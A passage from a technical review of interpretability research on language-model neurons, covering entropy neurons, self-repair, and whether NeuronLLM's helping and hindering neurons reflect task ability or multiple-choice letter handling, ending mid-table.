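In GPT-2 small, the running state has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They still affect the output because the final rescaling divides the state by its overall size. Suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so the division leaves the first part with length 0.6. If an entropy neuron increases the rest from 4 to 6, the total rises to 6.7 and the first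 part ends up with length 0.45. All the logits shrink by about a quarter, and the probabilities become more even.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the divisor constant made a large difference to the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

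They also found that one of these neurons, 11.2378 in GPT-2 small, slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right but prevented a much larger loss when the model was confident and wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss. The neuron is also very active when a passage repeats itself and the model becomes sure of what comes next. Holding the neuron at its earlier average during repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by up to 70%.

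Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Llama 2-7B as well. Would such neurons count as hindering in NeuronLLM's ranking? Suppose one of four options leads the others by 3 logits, and an entropy neuron halves all the logits:

| | Leading option | Each other option |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 87.0% | 4.3% |
| With the neuron | 59.9% | 13.4% |

The neuron lowers the leading option's probability by 27 points and raises each other option's by 9, so it seems to hinder when the leading option is correct and to help when another option is. The leading option stays in front either way. A neuron that only lowers confidence could therefore reach the bottom of a ranking based on probabilities, but silencing it would not change accuracy. Neurons like this can't explain gains of 14 or 17 points on sentiment.

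Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from how common each token is overall. One such neuron in a Pythia model lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, which increases the loss when the model's top prediction is correct. Because these neurons affect common and rare tokens differently, they can change which token the model ranks highest.

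### How far do these findings carry over?

The most detailed evidence comes from old, small models. McDougall and colleagues worked out the full mechanism of copy suppression only in GPT-2 small. They also found signs of it in GPT-2 medium, where the two heads that best fitted the pattern were among the three most negative on the name task. Researchers still use GPT-2 small and the name task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare their results with earlier work.

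*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different starting points, during training. According to Gurnee and colleagues, almost all universal neurons in later layers promote tokens, suppress them or do both. The 2025 study found that universal neurons mostly stayed universal as training continued, especially in the last layers, and that silencing them changed predictions far more than silencing other neurons. This suggests that suppression neurons in later layers aren't just leftovers from early training. However, the study measured the change with KL divergence, which doesn't show whether predictions got better or worse.

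### Side effects and competing answers

A neuron can hinder a task without suppressing anything if it promotes an answer that would be right in another context. In the name task, for example, some heads in GPT-2 small detect repeated names and steer the name movers away from them. In the standard sentence, this rules out "John". Wang and colleagues also repeated the correct name, "Mary", by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The correct name's average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23 logits, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. Steering away from repeated names normally helps the model but probably hinders it here, though Wang and colleagues don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

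Some heads also seem to support the wrong name directly. One mainly copies the first mention of "John", and another seems to copy the subject of a clause, which is also "John". Such copying would be useful in many other sentences.

Some interference is unavoidable because Llama 2-7B has 352,256 write vectors in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. A neuron that writes something unrelated to the question will usually change the gap between two options a little, and is about as likely to favour the wrong one as the right one. Each of these effects would normally be tiny, so they probably can't explain a large gain from silencing only 100 neurons.

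Competing answers seem to explain NeuronLLM's hindering neurons better than suppression of the right answer does, because on the entity questions these neurons mainly raised the wrong options. Li and colleagues also report that some neurons help with one task and hinder another.

### Can training leave harmful neurons in place?

There is a theoretical reason to expect few neurons that are harmful overall. Imagine multiplying one neuron's write vector by a number c, and let L(c) be the model's average loss on its training data. The unmodified model has c = 1. If training has reached a minimum, a small change in c cannot reduce the loss, so:

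L′(1) = average of (a × ∂L/∂a) = 0

The expression in brackets is the gradient-times-activation score, with the loss as the target function. The neuron may help on some tokens and hinder on others, but over all the training data these effects must cancel out.

Many models also train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. If the penalty is λ times the squared length of the write vector w, then at the minimum:

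L′(1) = −2λ‖w‖²

Every neuron with a non-zero write vector must help a little on average, or the weight penalty would shrink that vector. Making such a neuron slightly stronger would therefore reduce the prediction loss.

The argument has limits. Training normally stops before reaching a minimum, and developers often train a model further on different data. The equations also cover only small changes, and silencing a neuron is a large one. Perhaps most importantly, they concern the average loss over the training data, so a neuron can do a lot of harm on a kind of question that is rare in that data while barely affecting the average.

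Earlier work on image models is consistent with this. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored filters, which are roughly the image-model equivalent of neurons, using a method from game theory. They added filters to a network in a random order, recorded how much performance changed when a given filter was added, and averaged this change over many orders. A negative score means that the filter lowers performance on average.

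Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to a network that classified the gender of faces. It was 98% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity photographs it was trained on, but only 84.9% accurate on a dataset balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative scores on the balanced dataset raised accuracy there to 91.7% overall, and from 54.7% to 81.9% for black women. The filters were chosen using accuracy on that same dataset, so selection may account for part of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain the 27-point rise for black women.

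Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly, so the filters were of some use on the original data. Another experiment also found that filters harmful in one setting were useful in another. The researchers looked for filters that made an image classifier vulnerable to deliberately altered images. Removing 16 filters reduced the original attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also reduced accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%.

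The evidence from attention heads points more to redundancy than to harm. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) tested what happens when a layer keeps only its best head, chosen on separate data. In BERT, accuracy on a test of logical inference changed by between −0.96% and +0.07%, depending on the layer. It rose slightly for two layers, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Most heads in a layer could therefore be removed without much loss, but removing them did not clearly improve the model. One layer of a translation model was very different. Keeping a single head there reduced the model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by 18.89 points.

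Some neurons may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training and then got stuck. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this as one of five possible reasons why GPT-2 contains so many near-duplicate neurons, but they had no direct evidence for it.

### When silencing a component changes the others

These explanations are all harder to test because of self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has silenced. When Wang and colleagues silenced all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads largely took over. A researcher looking only at that drop would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

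Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. Silencing the name movers weakens the model's prediction of "Mary" before the negative heads act, so they suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the lead changed, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

So self-repair can hide the size of an effect, and in principle it can also reverse the sign. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the correct name's lead, and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. A backup head adds nothing while the name mover is working, but adds 2.5 when it is silenced:

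| | Name mover | Negative head | Backup head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Name mover silenced | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 |

Silencing the name mover increases the right answer's lead by 0.5, so the name mover seems to hinder the task, even though it directly adds more to that answer than anything else does. Wang and colleagues didn't find this reversal for the name movers as a group, but the example shows why we can't infer what a neuron writes from a negative score.

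Hindering components can also compensate for one another. If head 10.7 is silenced, the model still predicts the copied word when head 11.10 runs, and head 11.10 often suppresses the word instead. Silencing one hindering component can therefore make it look less important than it is.

Integrated gradients doesn't avoid the problem, because it lets later layers respond as the activation changes. It helps to also measure the direct effect by holding later components fixed, as Wang and colleagues did. If a neuron's direct effect is positive but its total effect is negative, later components are probably compensating or passing on an indirect effect.

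The value used for silencing also matters. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output as a constant. They used an average instead, as did Ghorbani and Zou. Li and colleagues set activations to zero, so some of the effects they measured may come from removing this constant rather than from removing the neuron's response to a question.

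### Telling the explanations apart

New questions can rule out chance. Distinguishing between the other explanations would take at least two more experiments. Researchers could silence the neurons on ordinary text and on other tasks, to find out whether they are useful there. They could also weaken the earlier layers' prediction of the correct answer and see whether the neurons become less active, as copy-suppressing heads do. The explanations predict different results:

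| Explanation | New questions from the same task, neurons silenced | Other text and tasks, neurons silenced | Activation when earlier layers stop predicting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No consistent gain | No consistent pattern | No consistent change |
| Useful suppression | Correct answer becomes more likely | Loss rises, mainly where the model is confident and wrong | Falls |
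| Another task or answer | Correct answer becomes more likely | Loss rises where that task or answer is relevant | Changes little |
| Plain harm | Correct answer becomes more likely | Loss stays the same or falls | No particular change expected |

The explanation that these neurons are simply harmful would be the hardest to confirm, because a neuron might be useful on some kind of text that nobody tested. The best test would use a large, varied sample of the model's own training data, but Meta has not released Llama 2's. Researchers could instead use a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo.

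Testing the neurons in small sets would also be better than testing them as one group of 100. If half suppress overconfident predictions and half promote competing answers, the group's average result would not match either explanation.

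## Do the neurons serve the task or the multiple-choice format?

In all four of NeuronLLM's tasks, the model has to work out which option is right and then give its letter, from A to D. A neuron that helps only with giving the letter would raise accuracy on every task, so NeuronLLM could rank it highly for all four, even though it has nothing to do with sentiment, entities or common sense.

The same problem affects hindering neurons. A neuron that pushes the model towards "A" on every question will lower the model's score on any test where the answer is usually another letter.

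### What the common neurons do alone

Li and colleagues found that the groups for different tasks overlap. They call a neuron "common" if it is in the helping groups of at least two of the four tasks, or in the hindering groups of at least two. They edited 100 common neurons and tested the models on each task. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy after editing 100 neurons from the task's own groups.

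| Model | Task | Before | Common neurons edited | Task's own neurons edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Entity recognition | 60 | 34 | 28 |
| | Chunking | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| | Sentiment | 56 | 30 | 19 |
| | Commonsense | 56 | 38 | 28 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Entity recognition | 70 | 32 | 25 |
| | Chunking | 53 | 28 | 26 |
| | Sentiment | 54 | 27 | 29 |
| | Commonsense | 67 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama 2-13B | Entity recognition | 74 | 67 | 50 |
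| | Chunking | 44 | 39 | 31 |
| | Sentiment | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| | Commonsense | 66 | 56 | 44 |

On average, the common neurons lowered Llama 2-7B's accuracy by 38.5% of its starting value, compared with 51.4% for each task's own neurons. The figures were 53.0% and 54.2% for Baichuan 2-7B, and 14.5% and 33.0% for Llama 2-13B.

Llama 2-13B gives the more informative result because its accuracy stayed well above chance after either edit. Editing the common neurons lowered its accuracy less than half as much as editing the task's own neurons. In Baichuan, the common neurons seem to account for nearly all of the drop, but both edits brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a stronger edit couldn't have lowered it much further.

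When used to raise accuracy, the common neurons achieved 67% of the average gain from each task's own neurons in Llama 2-7B, 83% in Baichuan and 59% in Llama 2-13B. These comparisons favor the common neurons, because NeuronLLM had selected each of them for at least two of the four test tasks. It would be fairer to choose common neurons from three tasks and test them on the fourth.

Li and colleagues attribute the consistent effects to abilities that different language tasks share. These could be abilities such as understanding a sentence or following an instruction, or simply the ability to choose an answer letter. The results fit both explanations because every task used answer letters.

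The evidence is more direct for QRNCA's common neurons, some of which promote option letters. Of the six examples Chen and colleagues show from the last two layers of Llama 2-7B, two promote letters, one month names, one punctuation and two everyday words such as "and" and "while". The "B" neuron also promotes "Bill" and "Bureau", so it probably isn't specialised for tests.

Many of NeuronLLM's common neurons are also in the later layers. That makes it plausible that some of them promote letters, but it doesn't show that they are the same neurons.

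### Neurons that affect mainly one task

Researchers were looking for task-specific neurons before NeuronLLM. Song, He and colleagues published *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* in 2024. Li and colleagues list its method among the earlier ones that account only for neurons that help.

To look for such neurons, Li and colleagues replaced the shared neurons in each task's groups with the next ones in the ranking. The replacements tended to be in earlier layers. Silencing or amplifying the new groups mainly affected the task they came from, with weaker effects on the other three. If NeuronLLM found only neurons for choosing letters, the effects should have been similar on every task with lettered answers.

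This evidence is partly circular, because removing neurons that matter for several tasks is bound to leave neurons with weaker effects across tasks. But the remaining neurons still had a clear effect on their own task, so the common neurons do not account for all of the effect.

The cross-task test in Llama 2-7B, described earlier, is stronger evidence that the neurons serve the task. Commonsense and sentiment both started at about 56%. Enhancing a task's own neurons raised its score to about 62%, while enhancing the other task's neurons lowered commonsense to about 50% and sentiment to about 46%. Neurons that only improved the choice of letters should have helped with both tasks.

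However, the commonsense set contained 500 neurons and the sentiment set 1,200, compared with 100 in the main experiments. Editing that many neurons could disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with the other task, and editing a random set of the same size would measure that disruption. Because the two sets differ in size, we also can't conclude from the two falls that commonsense neurons interfere more.

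Editing the 1,200 task-specific sentiment neurons raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7% of its starting value, while editing just 100 common neurons raised it by 15.4%. On commonsense questions, editing 500 task-specific neurons raised accuracy by 10.7%, while editing 100 common ones raised it by 5.3%. Common neurons therefore seem to matter more for the sentiment gain than for the commonsense gain, though larger edits can also do more incidental damage.

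A neuron can also be specific to one task and still depend on the format. The sentiment questions always have the same four options, including "not sure", while the commonsense questions have different options each time. Some sentiment neurons might help the model handle that fixed list. They would have little effect on commonsense questions and might be useless for describing a film review in ordinary prose.

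### Why amplifying one task's neurons can help another

Amplifying the neurons specific to one task sometimes improved other tasks too, whereas degrading them affected other tasks less. Li and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Suppose tasks X and Y both depend on an ability whose current strength is 0.6. X needs a strength of at least 0.5, so it benefits from the ability, but Y needs 1.0, so it doesn't. Doubling the strength to 1.2 improves performance on Y because the model can now use the ability there too. Silencing the ability harms X but not Y, which wasn't benefiting from it.

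This would also explain why NeuronLLM doesn't label these neurons as common. Its score tracks what changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its present value. On task Y, nothing changes in that range, and the benefit appears only at higher activations.

Li and colleagues present the threshold as an intuitive explanation but do not test it. Researchers could test it by multiplying the activations by 1.2, 1.4 and so on, and checking whether performance on Y improves suddenly at some point. A gradual improvement would suggest that the neurons had been helping with Y all along, but too weakly to be selected.

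### How a model gets from an option to a letter

Models can fail a multiple-choice question even when they know the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models were 100% accurate when they had to write the answer, "yellow", but some did much worse when they had to give the letter beside it. The missing skill is called symbol binding, the ability to link an answer to the symbol that stands for it.

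Earlier work cited in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) shows that models' answers also depend on the order of the options, the symbols used and the length of the options. NeuronLLM's shuffling moves the answers around but always leaves the letter A first and D last, so it can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option.

To find out when a model settles on an answer, Wong and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal state. They trained them on school science questions, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and then reassigned the letters without moving the options, so that the first option might be labelled C. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the option the model would choose, but not its new letter. Near the point where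 the model gives its answer, they could identify the new letter but not the position.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first pick an option by its content and later attach the letter. A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it, but they report that interventions on the models' internal states support the same conclusion.

By the last position in the prompt, the model has already done much of the computation for choosing an option, so scoring neurons only at that position would favour the ones that turn the choice into a letter.

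Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible for this later step. They ran the same question twice, with the correct answer under a different letter each time, and copied the model's internal state from one run into the other. In OLMo 7B Instruct, copying the state at layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the letter the model chose. The important layers were largely the same across datasets, as we would expect if all lettered tasks share the same mechanism.

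However, most of the effect came from attention heads, and NeuronLLM scores only feed-forward neurons. Its groups are therefore less likely to consist mainly of the binding machinery, though feed-forward neurons could still supply those heads with information or strengthen the model's preference for the letter afterwards. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that both attention heads and feed-forward blocks contribute directly to the correct letter in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the heads, which the paper calls "correct letter heads", attend to the label of the correct option.

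A single neuron may also matter for letter bias. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Li and Gao (2024) substantially reduced GPT-2's preference for "A" by changing one neuron's write vector.

### Which letter neurons pass NeuronLLM's filter?

NeuronLLM's filter for ambiguous neurons should catch those that favour the same answer letter every time, because they help when that letter is correct and hinder when it isn't. But the filter catches such a neuron only if both its scores are large enough to put it on the top and bottom lists.

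In the earlier example, the model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and each wrong option 20%. Suppose the three versions of each question are three of the four rotations, so each letter is correct in at most one version. The table shows the scores of four kinds of neuron, each with an activation of 1 when active.

| What the neuron does | Score if D is correct in one version | Score if D is correct in none | Result if both scores make the lists | Result if only scores beyond ±0.1 do |
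|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always promotes D | +0.08 | −0.24 | Dropped if both cases occur | Hindering |
| Always suppresses D | −0.08 | +0.24 | Dropped if both cases occur | Helping |
| Promotes D only when D is correct | +0.24 | 0 | Helping | Helping |
| Promotes all four letters equally | 0 | 0 | Not selected | Not selected |

With a cut-off of 0.1, a neuron that always promotes D never makes a top list, so it never gets conflicting labels. It makes a bottom list whenever D is not correct in any version of a question. If the letter that is never correct is random for each question, this happens for at least one of the five questions 76% of the time. The neuron could then count as hindering, even though its effects cancel out over all four rotations. For the same reason, a neuron that always suppresses D could count as helping.

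Neurons involved in symbol binding are even harder to filter out. A neuron that promotes D only when D is correct never lowers the correct option's probability, so it has no negative scores that conflict with its positive ones.

A more realistic binding neuron would promote D whenever the model has chosen the option under D, right or wrong. If the chosen option has a probability of 40% and the others 20%, the neuron's effect on the correct option is +0.24 per version when the model is right and −0.08 when it is wrong. The filter may drop such a neuron if the scoring questions include both cases. But the neuron will stay in the helping group if the lists include only the larger scores.

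Binding neurons could explain why NeuronLLM lowers accuracy more easily than it raises it. A model that can no longer connect options with letters has to guess, so its accuracy falls to about 25% on any task. Strengthening the connection helps little if the model already makes it well. But damage to a real task ability would also bring accuracy down to chance, so we can't tell from this pattern alone which kind of neuron is responsible.

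Letter bias could explain some of the gains. Suppose the correct option leads by 1 logit because of its content, but a neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the model is right only when the answer is A, which is 25% of the time. Silencing that neuron raises the model's accuracy to 100% without improving its understanding of the questions. Real gains would be much smaller, because the correct option's lead varies and is often negative.

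This possibility matters for the strongest evidence that hindering neurons exist, which is that silencing them alone improves sentiment accuracy. In Baichuan, enhancing 100 common neurons raised sentiment accuracy by 18 points, compared with 22 for sentiment's own neurons, so most of the improvement did not require neurons specific to sentiment. A shared letter bias or a shared language ability could explain this. Researchers could check for letter bias by counting how often the model chooses each letter before and after the edit.

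### The same task in two formats

The closest available evidence on whether the same components work without lettered options concerns attention heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each relation appeared in lettered questions and in open-ended ones, where the model wrote the answer itself. Some of the open-ended questions were in French or Spanish.

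The researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer illustrated a relation. They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is a "function vector", which can be added to the model's running state on another prompt to make the model perform the task.

For the same relation, such as "antonym", these heads' function vectors were nearly at right angles between lettered and open-ended questions. They should have been similar if the heads represented the relation abstractly. Within one format, the vectors were very similar even for different relations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B (1 means the same direction). *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that vectors from multiple-choice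 prompts cluster together regardless of the relation.

Opiełka and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mixes antonyms and French translations and ends with the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding the antonym vector from open-ended English questions raised this by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from lettered questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the options in those questions were labelled "(a)", "(b)" and so on.

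They also found heads whose outputs were much more similar across formats. A vector built from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 points, even when it came from lettered questions. But these heads barely overlapped with those that most affected the model's answers. NeuronLLM also selects neurons by their effect on the answer, so it might miss neurons that represent a task independently of its format.

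There are two reasons for caution in applying this to neurons. First, when Opiełka and colleagues moved activations between lettered and open-ended prompts, they found the same influential heads as before. So the heads were useful in both formats, even though their outputs differed.

Second, an attention head can write different vectors on different prompts, while a neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of one fixed vector. If feed-forward outputs also change direction between formats, the mixture of neurons or their activations must change. Neurons chosen on lettered questions would then be less likely than heads to work in free text, but nobody seems to have tested this with NeuronLLM's groups.

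### Testing the neurons without letters

To settle the question, researchers could select neurons using lettered questions and then edit them while the model does the same task in free text. For sentiment, a convenient first task, the prompt could end with "The sentiment of this review is" instead of listing four options, and researchers could compare the probabilities of "positive", "negative" and "neutral". Entity types would work in much the same way. For commonsense questions, the model could write its answer, and researchers would compare it with the correct one.

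"Neurons that help and neurons that hinder" should compare each edited model with the unedited model in the same format, because multiple-choice and free-text answers can differ even before any edit. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which the letter a model ranked first often disagreed with its longer written answer. Free-text accuracy before editing also needs to be well above chance and well below 100%, and editing random neurons from the same layers would provide a control.

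If the degrader lowers sentiment accuracy from 56% to 19% when the model answers with letters but hardly affects free-text answers, the neurons mainly serve the format. If it causes a similar loss in both, they serve the task, or at least something that both formats require. A smaller loss in free text would suggest a mixture. The hindering neurons need a separate test. If silencing them improves accuracy only when the model answers with letters, that would suggest letter bias.

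If the result depends on the format, two further checks would help to explain why. Replacing A, B, C and D with symbols such as Q, Z, R and X would show whether the neurons favour particular letters. The question about the colour of corn would test symbol binding, since it requires almost no other ability. If the model can still write "yellow" after the "sentiment" neurons are silenced, but can't give the letter beside it, those neurons have more to do with letters than with sentiment.

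## Do other examples or other scoring methods find the same neurons?

NeuronLLM chooses its neurons using five questions per task and one scoring method. Five other questions, or another method, might produce a different 100 neurons. The edits could still work, but it would then be misleading to treat any one list as the neurons that determine performance. Li and colleagues tested their groups on new questions, and Truth Neurons tested its neurons on a second half of the data. Both tests keep the selected neurons fixed, so they don't measure how many of the same neurons a new selection would find.

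### Grammar neurons in BERT

Researchers had questioned what recurring neurons mean before NeuronLLM. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, took the method Dai and colleagues had used to look for facts in BERT and applied it to grammar. One test used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model should prefer "those" to "that".

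The same neurons recurred across many examples. In sentences containing 283 different pairs of determiner and noun, one neuron in layer 10 had a high average score for both "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 had a high average score for both "these" and "those".

However, silencing these neurons mostly shifted probabilities and had a limited effect on which word the model chose. Niu and colleagues also argued that if a method for finding facts works just as well for grammar, the neurons it finds probably don't store knowledge. They think feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which don't fit the categories of grammar or fact.

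The answers in this test were always one of four words, so these neurons may recur only because the model keeps producing the same few outputs. The same problem applies to NeuronLLM, where the answers are letters.

### Measuring how often neurons recur

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured recurrence on a much larger scale in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, finding an object's colour in a passage (CopyColors), and answering easy and hard science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). CopyColors and the two ARC tasks have lettered options. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they scored 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

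The researchers paired every prompt with a similar one that had a different correct answer. For the lettered tasks, the second prompt listed the same options in another order. They used two methods to score whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and, separately, single neurons. EAP-IG is the shortcut for integrated gradients along a path from one prompt to another, here with five steps, and RelP is the form of relevance propagation described earlier. In the main analysis, they kept the top 10% for each example.

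Suppose a method selects five neurons for each of four examples:

| Example | Selected neurons | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | A, B, F, G, H | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | A, I, J, K, L | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | B, M, N, O, P | 1 of 5 |

Only neurons A and B are selected in at least half of the examples, so they form the task's recurring set. **Reuse** is the average share of an example's selected neurons that belong to this set. Here, reuse is 30%.

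**Necessity** compares silencing the recurring set with silencing an equal number of random neurons from outside it:

necessity = (accuracy with random neurons silenced − accuracy with recurring neurons silenced) / original accuracy

If the model scores 80% with all its neurons, 72% without two random neurons and 40% without A and B, necessity is (72 − 40) / 80 = 0.4.

The **specificity gap** is how much more a task's accuracy falls from silencing its own recurring set than from silencing those of other tasks. Silencing A and B lowers accuracy by 40 points. If silencing the other tasks' recurring sets lowers accuracy on this task by 10 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

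| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Components recur on most examples, but silencing those that EAP-IG finds for one task harms another task about as much as it harms the first. Very few neurons recur, but silencing those few harms their own task far more than silencing another task's neurons does.

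These results are compatible because each feed-forward block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. Two questions, or two tasks, can therefore depend on the same block but on different neurons within it.

A reuse of 3.9% is low but above chance. If a method picked a random 10% of the neurons for each of 1,000 examples, practically no neuron would appear in at least half of the examples, so reuse would be close to zero. When neurons had to appear in 75% of examples to count, reuse fell below 2%.

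The number of recurring neurons also varied widely by task. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG selected about 22,900 neurons per example. On CopyColors, 6,767 neurons recurred in at least half of the examples, but on ARC Challenge only 200 did. ARC Challenge is closer than CopyColors to NeuronLLM's commonsense task because its questions vary much more in content. When Michael Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of neurons for each question, about 2,300, just 28 recurred on ARC Challenge.

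### Important and specific, but rarely the same

Silencing a task's recurring neurons does a lot of damage, even though nearly all the neurons selected for any one question lie outside that set. Both can be true because reuse depends on how many neurons the method selects for each question, while necessity depends only on what happens when the recurring ones stop working. If A and B perform a step that most questions require, such as giving the answer in the right form, losing them will cause many errors. The other neurons may deal with what each question is about, which would explain why they change from one question to the next.

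In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the recurring set for ARC Challenge has 173 neurons, about 0.07% of the total. Silencing them removed at least 55% of the model's starting accuracy of about 57%, so it did no better than random guessing among four options. The other tasks' recurring sets had about 2,600 neurons on average, but silencing one of these sets removed only about 26% to 31% of starting accuracy.

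The CopyColors set in the same model has 6,874 neurons, almost six times the average for the other tasks, so silencing it might do more damage simply because it is larger. A fairer test of specificity would silence equal numbers of neurons from each task.

Recurring neurons can also be unimportant. In the name task, silencing them left accuracy unchanged. Michael Li and Subramani studied this in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal state into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Silencing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but silencing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name change with the example.

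This is a reason not to simply require neurons to recur. Such a rule could remove neurons that matter on one question and keep neurons that respond to the wording shared by every prompt. NeuronLLM's prompts also share much of their wording.

### Two scoring methods, two sets of neurons

The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either set, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For the same task and model, the recurring neurons found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average index of 0.16. At that index, two sets of 1,000 neurons would share about 276.

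That is far more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons in a model with 230,000 would share about 17, giving an index of 0.004. The two methods therefore pick up some of the same structure, but most of the neurons on one list are missing from the other. Addition was the only task for which the neuron index exceeded 0.3.

The two methods' component sets had an index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's component sets for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore altered the list of components more than changing the task did.

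Despite the small overlap, the neuron sets from the two methods were about equally necessary and almost equally specific. Silencing any of many different sets may disrupt the same task, or the shared neurons may account for most of the effect of silencing either set. Researchers could test this by silencing the shared neurons alone, and then the neurons found by only one method.

The Jaccard index can also make sets of very different sizes look more separate than they are. For neurons, it was at most 0.19 between any two tasks except the two ARC tasks. But if all 173 of Gemma 2 2B's ARC Challenge neurons were also among the 6,874 for CopyColors, the index would be only about 0.03. On average, another task's recurring set contained 63 of the 173, counting the closely related ARC Easy.

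### What can five questions show?

NeuronLLM doesn't require neurons to recur, but with only five questions, even a rule that did would have trouble finding the right ones.

Suppose 200 neurons each matter on half of a task's questions, and 20,000 others each matter on a fifth. If we score neurons on five questions and keep those that matter on at least three, about 100 of the 200 pass, but so do about 1,160 of the 20,000. Each neuron in the larger group has only a 5.8% chance of passing, but there are so many of them that they make up 92% of the neurons we keep. If we instead use 50 questions and keep neurons that matter on at least 20, about 188 of the 200 pass and only about 19 of the 20,000 do.

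These numbers are invented. NeuronLLM's neurons might recur more often than those in Michael Li and Subramani's study because it selects only 100 neurons for each group, and the strongest neurons may recur more consistently. Another possible reason is that its score measures a neuron's effect relative to zero, while EAP-IG and RelP compare two prompts. If a neuron responds equally to every film review, its activation hardly changes when someone reorders the options, so comparing those two prompts gives it a score near zero, while NeuronLLM can give it a high score.

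The comparison between prompts may make some letter neurons look irregular. A neuron that promotes "A" matters mainly when A is the correct answer in one of the two prompts. If the four letters are equally common, that happens in about half of the pairs, which puts the neuron right at the threshold for counting as recurring.

Michael Li and Subramani also didn't divide neurons into helping and hindering groups, so their results make it a serious possibility that NeuronLLM's groups are unstable but don't directly measure whether they are.

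### Repeating the selection

Li and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether different examples lead to the same neurons, but one would be fairly simple. Researchers could take 100 new questions from one task, divide them into 20 sets of five and run NeuronLLM's selection on each set. They could then compare the neurons selected from each pair of sets and count how many helping and how many hindering neurons overlap.

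Two random sets of 100 from Llama 2-7B's 352,256 neurons would share 0.03 neurons on average (100 × 100 / 352,256). The real baseline should be somewhat higher because NeuronLLM's neurons are not spread evenly over the layers. If they all came from a quarter of the model, random sets from that quarter would share 0.11 on average. Sharing five neurons would be far above chance, even though 95% of the list would have changed.

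A small overlap wouldn't prove that the scores are mostly noise. Choosing the top 100 out of hundreds of thousands is so strict that small changes in score can replace much of the list. If the scores followed a normal distribution, we would expect these overlaps:

| Correlation between scores from two sets of five questions | Shared neurons out of 100 |
|---|---|
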